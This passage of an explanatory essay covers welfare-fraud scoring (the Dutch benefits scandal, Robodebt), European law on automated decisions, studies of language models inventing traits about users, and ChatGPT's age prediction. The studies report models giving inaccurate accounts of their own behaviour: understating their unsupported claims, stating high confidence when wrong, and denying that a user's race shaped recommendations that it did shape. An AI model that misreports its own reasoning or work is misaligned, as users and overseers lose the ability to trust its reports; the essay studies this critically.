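The model helped determine which families were treated harshly, but it was only one cause of the scandal. Officials interpreted the law to mean that a family could lose its entire benefit for the year over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, and they demanded tens of thousands of euros from parents who had made minor errors or none. They also accused people without using a computer. In one well-known case, they suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used it, a crude inference from the group to its members. The parliamentary inquiry's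 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021.

### When a score justifies a check

In each country a weak signal became an official finding, the accused had to disprove it, and nobody in charge knew how often it was wrong. These failures reinforce each other. If an accusation stands unless the person refutes it, everyone who gives up, moves house or can't find a payslip is recorded as a confirmed case. The system then appears accurate because it has stopped collecting evidence of its errors. A machine learning model can do further damage, because its next version may learn from those records.

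Defenders of such systems are right that agencies can't examine every claim and that some money goes to the wrong people. Michigan's auditor later estimated that the state had paid $10.2 billion to people who were ineligible or might have been, according to Bridge Michigan. If an agency can check only one claim in fifty, choosing at random wastes most of the checks and bothers more honest people for each overpayment it finds. The discrepancies flagged in Australia also led to real evidence in some cases. The 2021 judgment describes about 202,000 class action members whose debts officials had worked out from payslips, bank statements and similar information, without relying on averaging.

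This is a good argument for targeted checks, but it doesn't extend to conclusions, because the two need very different levels of confidence. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged person was overpaid. If a check costs *C*, including the person's own time, and recovers *R* when there was an overpayment, it is worthwhile when

*p* > *C*/*R*

With a cost of A$200 and a recovery of A$2,000, *p* needs to exceed only 10%. To demand the money without a check, the agency has to weigh the benefit *G* of a correct demand against the harm *H* of a false one, and the condition becomes

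*p* > *H*/(*G* + *H*)

If a false demand does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, *p* must exceed 90%. The detector in the first section, whose flags were right 32% of the time, easily passes the first test but fails the second. Even a flag that passed both should usually be checked if checking is easy. The Wisconsin court in *State v. Loomis* made a similar distinction when it let judges consider a risk score but not base a prison sentence on it.

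A check must also be able to clear people who were wrongly flagged. Where possible, the agency should keep paying people during the check, and an official should look for the missing facts, as Australia's officers did before 2015. The agency should also put a small random sample of claims through the same check. Otherwise, it can't tell whether its flags do better than chance, or what they miss.

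### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers profiling by companies and governments, with or without machine learning. Its accuracy principle, in Article 5, requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for their purpose.

It is less clear how that applies to a guess. If a customer is a man, "this customer is a woman" is inaccurate, but "people with this purchase history are women 70% of the time" may still be accurate. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces a similar law, says in its AI guidance that an inference doesn't have to be right every time, but that records should identify it as a statistically informed guess and include its provenance. A database field containing only the word "female"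 does not meet that standard.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

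In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned a German woman who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. Until then, companies that calculated scores could argue that the bank or shop made the decision. The ruling matters well beyond credit because it considers how people use a score rather than who formally makes the decision. If an official routinely follows an unexplained risk score, that official's involvement may not be enough to take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts automated decisions.

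An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. A mathematical formula is not enough, but it may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Many Robodebt recipients would have spotted the error at once if they had been given a similar explanation, for example that the government had assumed they earned A$1,000 in every fortnight.

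Both rulings are final because the court's interpretations of EU law cannot be appealed, but the wording they interpret could change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also make the contract exception available even where a human could have made the decision.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned the use of AI systems to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on personality traits. The Act's preamble lists nationality, number of children and type of car among the traits that can't justify such a prediction. The ban doesn't cover systems that help humans assess someone's involvement in a crime using objective, verifiable facts linked to it. It also doesn't clearly cover a model that predicts mistakes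 on benefit forms, as the Dutch one did. The Act classes AI that authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits as high-risk, which brings duties on accuracy and human oversight, but in late 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those duties until as late as December 2027.

Robodebt would probably fall outside the AI Act, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The GDPR has no such exclusion, so a European government that wanted to raise debts by averaging income would need a law that authorized the automated decisions and protected the people affected. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also addressed its recommendations to automation in general. It called for a legal framework, a clear route to review, plain explanations, and publication of the rules so that outside experts could examine them.

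## Do language models invent traits for the people they talk to?

The governments in the previous section set out to infer something about people, but a chatbot can attribute traits to its user while doing another task. Suppose someone mentions their job, a hobby and a cat, then asks for a dating profile. The profile may add that they love deep conversations and want to settle down. No score or flag marks these additions, so they look the same as the facts the user provided.

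In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), Sun, Zhang and Sheng used a test called MirageBench to measure how often language models invent traits for users. They call any claim about a user that goes beyond the evidence an "over-inference".

### What models add to three facts

MirageBench contains 150 invented people, or personas. Each has a profile of 15 attributes, such as occupation, diet and relationship status, and three statements the persona supposedly made to an assistant. One persona is a software engineer who mentions working at a startup in Seattle, going rock climbing at the weekend, and having a cat that knocked over a coffee. The models saw only the three statements, then wrote a dating profile, planned a weekend in an unfamiliar city, wrote a letter of recommendation, chose a $100 birthday gift, described the user's home, and named the user's biggest source of stress.

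A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, acted as the judge. It divided each reply into individual claims about the user and sorted them into four classes:

| Class | Example | Average share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded: restates what the user said | A user who described a climbing trip enjoys rock climbing | 26% |
| Reasonable: one common-sense step further | A user who is still watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl | 33% |
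| Stereotype: relies on a group the user belongs to | A software engineer's apartment has a modern, functional design | 11% |
| Fabricated: has no basis in what the user said | A climber with a cat wants a partner who shares their passion for adventure | 31% |

The last two classes count as over-inference. Sun and colleagues tested 12 models available in mid-2026 and collected 143,616 claims. The rate of over-inference averaged 42%, ranging from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A typical reply made roughly 13 claims about the user, and five or six of them were unsupported.

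These claims were unsupported, but many may have been true. The judge could see each persona's full profile, but counted any claim that went beyond the three statements as over-inference, even if the profile confirmed it. The 42% is therefore not an error rate. A guess that a software engineer likes science fiction will often be right, but it is based on the occupation rather than on evidence of this engineer's taste in books.

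The task made more difference than the model did:

| Task | Over-inference | Unsupported claims per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 58% | 10 |
| Letter of recommendation | 48% | 7 |
| Main source of stress | 40% | 4 |
| Weekend itinerary | 39% | 6 |
| Dating profile | 29% | 3 |
| Birthday gift | 27% | 3 |

Of the 150 personas, 50 fitted common stereotypes, 50 defied them (such as a male kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts weights), and 50 were neutral. Over-inference was 45% for the stereotypical personas, 44% for the neutral ones and 37% for those that defied stereotypes. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that stereotypes cause some of the over-inference. Another possible reason for the lower rate is that unusual facts give a model more to write about, so it embellishes less.

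### How much invention did the tasks require?

Writing a convincing letter of recommendation from three remarks about a job, a hobby and a pet requires making up some achievements, and a user who asks what the assistant thinks their home looks like is asking for a guess. The instructions also told the models to be "specific and personalized". The classification ignored hedging, so "your apartment probably has a modern design" counted as a stereotype just as a flat statement would. The rate therefore measures how much the models added, not how sure they sounded.

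Sun and colleagues reply that a request is not evidence about the user, so if someone asks for a weekend itinerary, they count the claim that this person is planning a weekend trip as fabricated. This rule is too strict, because asking for an itinerary is good evidence of a planned trip. The researchers accept that their rule makes the fabrication rates for such tasks an upper limit.

The objection applies less to gift suggestions, because a model can suggest a chalk bag to a user who climbs without claiming anything else about them. Still, 27% of the claims in these replies were unsupported, and the best model's rate was 22%. The 27% figure is a better estimate of how often models make unsupported claims when the task doesn't require them than the 42% figure is.

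To check the judge's work, one person classified 400 claims, 100 from each class, without seeing the judge's labels or which model had made each claim. The annotator and the judge agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim was an over-inference. In 14 of the 20 disagreements, only the annotator called the claim an over-inference. If the same pattern held for all the claims, the average rate would rise from 42% to about 46%. But a second person might draw the line between a reasonable inference and a stereotype differently. The judge also comes from the same company as Claude Opus 4.6, which had the second-lowest rate in the test. Sun and colleagues leave a check with a different judge model to future work.

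The models did much better when the researchers asked them to say what they could reasonably infer from the three statements and to label each claim as stated or inferred. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these claims incorrect. The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because in the judge's assessment of the six tasks, "incorrect" referred to accuracy, whereas over-inference includes unsupported claims that happen to be true. Still, the result suggests that the models can be far more careful when the question is about the evidence.

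### When guesses go into memory

Users can delete an invented trait they see in a dating profile, but one stored in an assistant's memory can affect later replies without their seeing it. In a small pilot by Sun and colleagues, two personas sent eight messages each, and the models updated a stored profile after every message. By the end, GPT-5.5 had stored an average of 125 inferred attributes per persona and Claude Opus 4.6 about 105. GPT-5.4 nano had only 15 because it replaced most of its memory each time.

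Some of this growth came from the instructions, which told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. But no model was observed withdrawing an inference because of a contradiction, though the instructions allowed it. For example, GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" after the second message and kept that entry when the user later described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". The two aren't strictly incompatible, and eight messages from each of two personas can't have contained many clear contradictions. The pilot shows how guesses could pile up in a memory that doesn't record which entries are guesses, but it can't show how often this happens to real users.

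### Guessing from a neutral question

Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, gave models even less evidence. They collected 212 everyday questions that contained no information about the person asking, such as how to apply for a business loan or improve a credit score. They asked 18 models to infer the person's gender, race, income and education, and whether the person lived in a city or the countryside.

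GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 assigned traits to the user for almost every question, while GPT-5 almost always abstained. When asked what to know before going on a cruise, one model inferred that the user was female because women supposedly plan ahead more, white because more white people take cruises, and well paid because cruises cost money.

The researchers asked the models for these guesses. They listed two options for each trait, told the model to "decide on the best options", and didn't offer "unknown" as an answer. The rate therefore partly measures how readily a model follows instructions. In a second version, the researchers offered "unknown" and told the models not to rely on stereotypes. Guesses about gender and race then almost disappeared in several of the models that had made them most often, though some guesses about education remained. Because the researchers made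 both changes at once, it is unclear which mattered more.

Compliance can't explain everything, because with the same prompt, Qwen2.5-72B inferred education for more than 95% of the questions but seldom assigned a gender or race. Most models also chose male far more often than female, and nearly all of them favored white, high-income, urban and highly educated. Some of this is sensible for a model that has to choose. If the only options are Black and white and the person is probably American, "white" is more likely to be right. But about half of all people are women, so the same reasoning doesn't justify a strong preference for "male". The models' explanations linked software and finance with men, and caregiving and travel planning with women.

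Panda and colleagues also tested whether such guesses affect ordinary answers. They had three models answer each question normally, as if for a man, and as if for a woman. The normal answers were slightly closer in meaning to the version for the gender the model had guessed. This is weak evidence that the guess shaped the answer, because the topic could have shaped both the guess and the answer. If a model associates investing with men, its normal answer to a question about mutual funds may resemble its answer for a man even if it assumed nothing about the user.

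### Which answer did the teenager write?

In MirageBench and DAIQ, most of the claims had too little evidence to justify them. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, studied a case where the evidence was misleading. Three community college students had handwritten answers to an exam question that asked what happiness is and whether they were happy. A 17-year-old boy wrote formally that happiness has many interpretations, and that he was content but unsure whether he was happy. A 28-year-old woman wrote that happiness comes from within, and listed her home, food and car. A 45-year-old man wished for season tickets to an ice hockey team.

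Lee gave the three texts to six models in 1,081 sessions. In the basic version, the models had to match each text to one of three labels, each giving a writer's age and gender, and state their confidence. Random matching would get a third of the labels right. In another version, the models saw no labels and had to estimate the ages. An estimate for the teenager counted as correct if it was within three years of 17 or was a range that included 17.

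| Model | Labels matched correctly | Average stated confidence | Teenager's text matched correctly | Teenager's age correct without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 92% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 71% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 19% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 10% | 0% |

Three of the models did about as well as chance, yet their average confidence ranged from 73% to 88%. GPT-4o got all three labels wrong in 24 of 42 sessions, compared with about 14 expected from random matching. These models usually attributed the teenager's text to the 28-year-old woman, apparently because they treated formal and cautious writing as a sign of age, though a 17-year-old writing for a teacher has good reason to write that way. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, as it was right 94% of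 the time but only 67% confident.

Lee chose texts in which style and age conflict, so these percentages don't measure how often models misjudge age from writing in general. Each model saw the same three texts repeatedly, so the forty sessions show how consistently it misreads those texts but not how it would read others. The study also didn't compare the models with people, who might make the same mistake. The original signed papers are lost, so nobody can recheck the ages. The study does establish that a model can wrongly infer what type of person wrote a text from its style, and report high confidence in that inference.

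### Choosing from a list and answering freely

All six models did worse on the teenager's text when they had no labels to choose from. Some of that drop is reasonable, because the labels showed that one of the writers was 17. Without them, a model has to account for how likely a 17-year-old author is. Most people who write reflectively about happiness are adults, so an adult is a sensible guess. The open-ended test was also stricter, because it counted a guess of 21 as wrong, even though the same estimate might have led a model to pick the right label from the list.

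The drop still matters for anyone who wants to use such a system. Claude Fable 5 matched the teenager's text correctly 92% of the time, but that score depended on comparing three writers and ruling out two labels. In practice, a system usually sees one user at a time, without a list of answers that is certain to include the right one. Tests that supply such a list can make a system look much better than it would be in use.

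Small changes in context also affected accuracy. When Lee said that the texts came from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. Calling the texts a written survey did not cause a similar drop. Reminding the models that writers adapt their style to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%, and with the same reminder Claude Fable 5 matched all 72 labels correctly. The reminder had no detectable effect on the three weakest models.

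### Confidence when the true odds are known

Usually nobody knows how confident a model should be about one person. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this difficulty by asking about lifespans. Eleven models, released in 2024 and 2025, were given a person's sex and current age. They guessed the person's age at death and gave the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the actual chance for people of that age and sex.

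For guesses that had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the actual chance of being right was under 10%. For guesses within 20 years, their average confidence was 81% and the actual chance was 92%. The models adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the question, but by too little, so they were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest. Precise claims about a person are similarly hard, so this evidence suggests that models are most likely to be overconfident when making them.

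Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated than the others. The five reasoning models had an average confidence of 53.5% and would have been right 54.2% of the time. The other six had an average confidence of 66.5% and would have been right 52.8% of the time. Models can therefore be well calibrated about a person, at least when the evidence is two plain facts and reliable statistics exist. Estimating a probability from a chat history is much harder.

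### Traits that affect an answer without appearing in it

A language model can also adjust its answers to an inferred trait without mentioning it. Researchers have looked for this inside the models and in their answers.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, examined Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, three small open models. They created 14,000 conversations in which a simulated user asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some of the topics were neutral and others matched stereotypes about a group. The researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the user's age, gender, race or social class from the numbers a model computes while processing a conversation. They trained the probes on introductions in which users either stated the trait or said nothing about it.

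When users who had not described themselves asked the models questions such as "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time. But after conversations about stereotypically Asian topics, Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

A probe may respond to the topic of a conversation instead of an assumption about the user. For example, a probe trained to detect Asian users could respond to the mention of Japanese food in a conversation about miso soup. Another reason for caution is that the readings for Llama and Gemma drifted toward "child" after neutral conversations with no clues about age, which is hard to explain as an inference from anything the user wrote.

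The models' answers provide evidence that doesn't depend on probes. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", without ever having said which culture that was. Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop instead of asking.

Stating a trait helped, but a weak clue sometimes outweighed the user's plain statement. When users gave their gender and then discussed topics associated with another one, Llama's probe indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. Gemma also became 8 to 26 percentage points more likely to mention the stereotyped gender in its answers.

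Neplenbroek and colleagues could largely correct this by adjusting a model's internal numbers toward the gender or group that the user had stated. For users who had stated nothing, adjusting them toward "no information" worked less well, and the models' answers then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reads and changes the internal representation of 13 user attributes, including education and trust in AI, also in small open models. It found that the representation influences whether a model refuses a request.

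In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) studied larger commercial models by looking only at their answers. They sent about 120,000 artificial requests for advice on choosing an American university or a neighborhood in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race, while others hinted at it through dialect or by mentioning something associated with a racial group, such as an organization that mainly serves Black communities. The researchers used government data to calculate the share of people in each recommended place who were of the user's race.

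That share was higher for users who mentioned such associations than for users who gave no hint, even though they hadn't asked the model to consider race. Dialect alone had little effect. The shift was much larger when Black, Hispanic or Asian users stated their race. White users received similar recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race.

Some users want advice tailored to their race. A Black student who states their race may well hope to hear about historically Black colleges, and a model that ignored it would give them the same advice as everyone else. Kantharuban and colleagues point out that this standard advice already suited white users best. The objection is to a model that tailors its advice based on a hint about race and doesn't tell the user. People of any race can volunteer with an organization that serves Black communities, and doing so is weak evidence of where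 they want to live.

### Why models fill the gaps

Models are good at finding personal information that a conversation contains. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) tested a model on 240 artificial conversations that disclosed 2,166 personal attributes. The model's first guess was correct for 76.5% of them. It did better on demographic and economic facts (80%) than on mental health (75%), because people tend to state their age or marital status plainly but describe their mental health indirectly. Zaman and Garimella showed that real conversations can be informative too, by obtaining gender labels from chat histories. Over-inference becomes a problem when a model has no more evidence but keeps making claims about the person just as confidently.

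Some of the extra material comes from population patterns that the model learned in training. If software engineers in the training text tend to live in modern apartments, a modern apartment is a likely continuation when the user is a software engineer. Earlier sections examined this step from a group to a member, but here the model makes it in the middle of a sentence. Such patterns may account for more than the 11% of claims that were labeled as stereotypes in MirageBench. Another 31% were labeled as fabricated, but the judge and the annotator disagreed most about the line between these two classes, and many of the fabricated details, such as warm lighting and a few plants, are also typical of homes in general.

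The type of text also matters. Letters of recommendation praise leadership and describe achievements, so a model that imitates them will supply both. In the model-written letters, 40% of the claims were fabricated and only 8% were stereotypes. The fabrications probably come from the need to complete the letter, since a model can write that a user showed exceptional leadership without relying on a stereotype about their job.

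Reply length doesn't explain the differences between models, although longer replies can include more invented traits. Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies contained about 13,000 claims and had the lowest rate of over-inference, while GPT-4o mini's contained about 10,400 and had one of the highest rates.

Training can also reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer answers that sound sure, training on their ratings could also teach models to express more confidence than they should.

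The evidence for this explanation is indirect, but it suggests that companies can train models to be more careful. In Lee's study, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024 never declined to label the writers, while GPT-5.6 Sol from 2026 declined in 15 sessions, sometimes on the grounds that nobody could reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous text. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was also close to its accuracy, while GPT-4o's was 60 points too high. In DAIQ, GPT-5 almost always abstained and the older GPT-4.1 mini almost never did. OpenAI changed many things between these models, so we can't tell from this comparison which change was responsible. Newer models are also not always more careful, since DeepSeek V4 is recent too and never abstained in Lee's study.

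### Can a model report its own over-inference?

The simplest safeguard would be to ask the model which of its claims are unsupported. Sun and colleagues tried this by having each model classify the claims in its own replies. When comparing replies from the same model, these self-reports helped identify the ones in which the judge found more over-inference. The AUC was 0.75 or higher for eight of the 12 models and lowest for Qwen3-8B, at 0.58, only a little better than chance.

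Models' classifications of their own claims were a misleading way to compare them. Qwen3-8B classified only 13% of its claims as over-inference, the lowest share of any model, but the judge put the share at 49%, the highest. Kimi K2.5 reported 58%, while the judge found 43%. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the self-reported ranking and the judge's was −0.60, so the models that reported the least over-inference tended to have the most by the judge's count. Sun and colleagues call this the self-monitoring inversion. They suggest that some models apply a stricter standard to their own claims.

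With only 12 models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from −0.90 to +0.06, which includes zero. The result also depends heavily on two models that reported very little over-inference, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini. Without them, the correlation is −0.33, which could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that a low self-reported rate is no evidence that one model is more careful than another. The data are too thin to show that a low rate indicates a less careful model.

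Stated confidence had similar weaknesses in Lee's study, differing more between models than between a model's right and wrong answers. GPT-5.6 Sol looked well calibrated on average, with 64% confidence and 63% accuracy, but it was no more confident when right than when wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were slightly more confident when wrong. The study used only three texts, so a single text that a model confidently misread could produce that pattern. An earlier study, *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), found that models stated more confidence when told to answer as an expert than as a layperson, though their accuracy stayed about the same.

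A model's stated confidence also depends on how it is asked. In another version of the test, Lee had the models divide 100% among the three possible writers of each text. Based on the average spread of its answers, GPT-4o gave its top label at most about 62% on average, compared with a stated confidence of 86% in the basic version. For DeepSeek V4, the corresponding figures were 73% and 88%. Rating every alternative revealed doubt that a single confidence score had hidden. It didn't make the weak models more accurate, and DeepSeek V4 gave the true label only 25% on average, less than the 33% an equal split would have given it.

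Explanations after the fact can be even more misleading. In the basic version of the test, DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six models. When Lee revealed the right answers and asked the models to explain their choices, DeepSeek V4 used the word "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model. Many readers would take this as a sign of good judgment.

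Kantharuban and colleagues asked their models whether the user's race had influenced the recommendations. When Gemini 1.5 Pro's answer to Black users was no, the neighborhoods it had recommended to them were 17.8% Black on average, compared with 11.3% for users who gave no hint of their race. In some other cases there was little or no difference. For universities, GPT-4o mini's figure was 11.2% both for Black users who received that answer and for users who gave no hint. The researchers could make this comparison because they had sent requests with and without the hint, whereas a model answering the question had no access to the recommendations it would have given the same user without it.

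## How do platforms guess a user's age, and what do they do with doubt?

In Lee's study, models guessed strangers' ages from a few sentences, with no consequences for the strangers. Several online platforms now estimate their users' ages from behavior and change what those users can see or do. A platform often can't tell whether someone is 17 or 19, but it still has to choose which version of the service to give them, so it needs a rule for acting on an uncertain estimate.

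### How ChatGPT decides who is under 18

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. Its signals include how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, also lists the general topics a user talks about.

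Apart from the stated age, these clues are indirect. Someone who asks about algebra homework at 4 p.m. could be a student, a parent or a tutor. Facebook Likes could place a user's age only to within about 13 years either way. Months of chats may well reveal more than Likes did, but a cutoff at 18 separates people who behave much alike, such as students in their last year of school and students in their first year of college.

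ChatGPT automatically gives the restricted version to users who say they are 13 to 17, but an age estimate can override an adult birth date. A person's plain statement should usually outweigh weak clues from behavior. Age is a reasonable exception, because a child who wants the adult version has a motive to give a false date, and few adults have a motive to claim to be 15.

The restricted version has been ChatGPT for Teens since August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes study tools, break reminders and stronger safeguards on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content. OpenAI's rules for users under 18 also bar the chatbot from using romantic language or implying that it has feelings.

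Predictions can change, so an account may move to the teen version after a long time in the adult one. The user then receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. Adults can do this through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. A selfie doesn't show a birth date, so that check is also an estimate. Once a user verifies their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

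### One error rate out of two

Neither the January announcement nor the help page gives an error rate. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's technology was at one point misidentifying about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof.

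Engadget calculated that with around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week, a 12% error rate would put millions of minors in the adult version. That is roughly right if the rate applies to all of them. If it applies only to those who hid their age, the number is smaller, because many teenagers give their real birth date and need no prediction. OpenAI may also have improved the system since then.

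Even an exact figure for missed minors would be only half of what an outsider needs. The other half is the share of adults whom the system wrongly restricts. Suppose that 100 million minors and 900 million adults use ChatGPT each week, which is roughly in line with published totals, and that the system catches 88% of the minors:

| Share of adults wrongly restricted | Adults restricted | Minors restricted | Restricted users who are minors |
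|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 88 million | 91% |
| 5% | 45 million | 88 million | 66% |
| 20% | 180 million | 88 million | 33% |

All three rows are consistent with the reported 12%. Without the second rate, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether a typical restricted user is a teenager or an adult. Overall rates also would not show how errors differ between groups of users. A system could identify nearly all 13-year-olds and miss most 17-year-olds, or restrict adults who work nights far more often than those who don't.

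Some adults have ended up in the teen version of ChatGPT. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from paying subscribers, some of whom said they would rather cancel than upload a selfie, but it gives no counts. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) reports that YouTube's age prediction wrongly caught "countless" accounts owned by adults. Complaints are a poor way to compare this error with the opposite one, because a 15-year-old who gets the adult version has no reason to complain.

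Appeals reveal only some of the mistakes. If an adult is mistaken for a minor and ignores the prompt or refuses to share a selfie, the data look the same as if the system had judged correctly. Robodebt had the same problem with people who never answered its letters.

### Acting on a 10% chance

A platform can reasonably restrict someone who is probably an adult. Let *p* be the chance that a user is a minor, *C*<sub>FP</sub> the cost of restricting an adult (a false positive), and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of missing a minor (a false negative). Restricting the user has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) · *C*<sub>FP</sub>, and leaving them alone has an expected cost of *p* · *C*<sub>FN</sub>. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

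*p* > *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>)

If missing a minor is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, a platform should restrict an account when the probability that its user is a minor exceeds 10%. The rule for demanding repayment of a welfare debt had the same form, but its threshold was 90% because a false accusation was the worse error.

If a calibrated system assigns each of 100 users a 12% chance of being a minor, about 88 of them are adults. Given the relative harms of restricting an adult and failing to restrict a minor, the platform should restrict all 100. But it should not record them as minors, because each is still probably an adult. If it does, an analyst who counts teenage users will get too high a number, and a later model trained on those records may learn the same error.

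ChatGPT's settings show users whether it treats them as under 18 or as adults. Those treated as under 18 can't tell from this whether the system was nearly certain they were minors or classified them that way as a precaution.

The right threshold also depends on what the adult version allows. OpenAI had planned an "adult mode" with erotic text chats but postponed it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Launching it would make mistaking a minor for an adult more harmful and so lower the threshold. Some users would then move to the teen version even though the evidence about their age hadn't changed.

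*C*<sub>FN</sub> should include only the harm that the restrictions would have prevented. If they prevented half of the harm to a minor, the nine in the example would become 4.5, and the threshold would rise to 18%. How well the restrictions work is disputed. The Youth AI Safety Institute, run by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT before and after the August launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that the teen version refused explicit sexual roleplay but missed more than one in four cases where reviewers thought a crisis referral was warranted. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, adds that in cases warranting a crisis resource, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23% after the launch. OpenAI says its own larger-scale data show more hotline referrals for users under 18.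 The before-and-after comparison used accounts registered to teenagers in both periods, so it doesn't measure how much safer the teen version is than the adult one.

A platform can also use milder protections. Suppose these burden an adult a quarter as much as full restriction and prevent half as much harm to a minor. If leaving a minor unprotected is nine times as bad as fully restricting an adult, mild protections are the best choice when *p*, the probability that the user is a minor, is between about 5% and 14%. Below that range the platform should do nothing, and above it the platform should restrict fully. If about one user in ten is a minor, a new account with no history would fall within the range for mild protections.

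OpenAI says it can take up to two weeks to predict a user's age, and that users get some added content protections in the meantime, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*).

### When a user says they are 13

In January, OpenAI promised that when it is not confident about someone's age, "we default to a safer experience". The Youth AI Safety Institute tested how this works for teenagers who register as adults. Over a week, Fowler writes, testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts on topics such as starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version. They then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. The chatbot used the stated age in one reply, which began, "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing", but the separate system that classifies accounts kept them in the adult category.

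OpenAI answered that it deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting a stated age. The test ran for one week, but OpenAI says a prediction can take two, so the accounts might have switched later. The testers were also adults posing as teenagers. If they logged in during office hours and otherwise used ChatGPT like adults, some of the signals may have correctly pointed to an adult.

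These are fair objections to the test, but they don't fully justify the delay. Suppose that only 3% of accounts with an adult birth date belong to minors, and that a minor is 20 times as likely as an adult to write repeatedly that they are 13. A user who does so would then have a 38% chance of being a minor. That is too low to conclude that the user is a child, but far above a 10% threshold for restricting the account.

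Reacting quickly to the message "I'm 13" can restrict adults by mistake, since a parent asking on a child's behalf or a novelist writing dialogue may also type it. Such an adult could undo the restriction by verifying their age, but if ChatGPT waited to react, a real 13-year-old would spend a week or more with weaker protections. On these assumptions, ChatGPT should apply the full protections first, then wait for more signals before settling on an age category.

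The test used accounts that testers had deliberately registered as adults, so it can't provide an error rate for real teenagers. Torney and Radesky had asked for that information when the product launched, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, pointing out that nobody outside OpenAI knew how well it detects teenagers who give a false age or use ChatGPT without logging in. The institute receives funding from philanthropy and industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, and says it keeps full editorial independence.

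### Discord leaves some ages undecided

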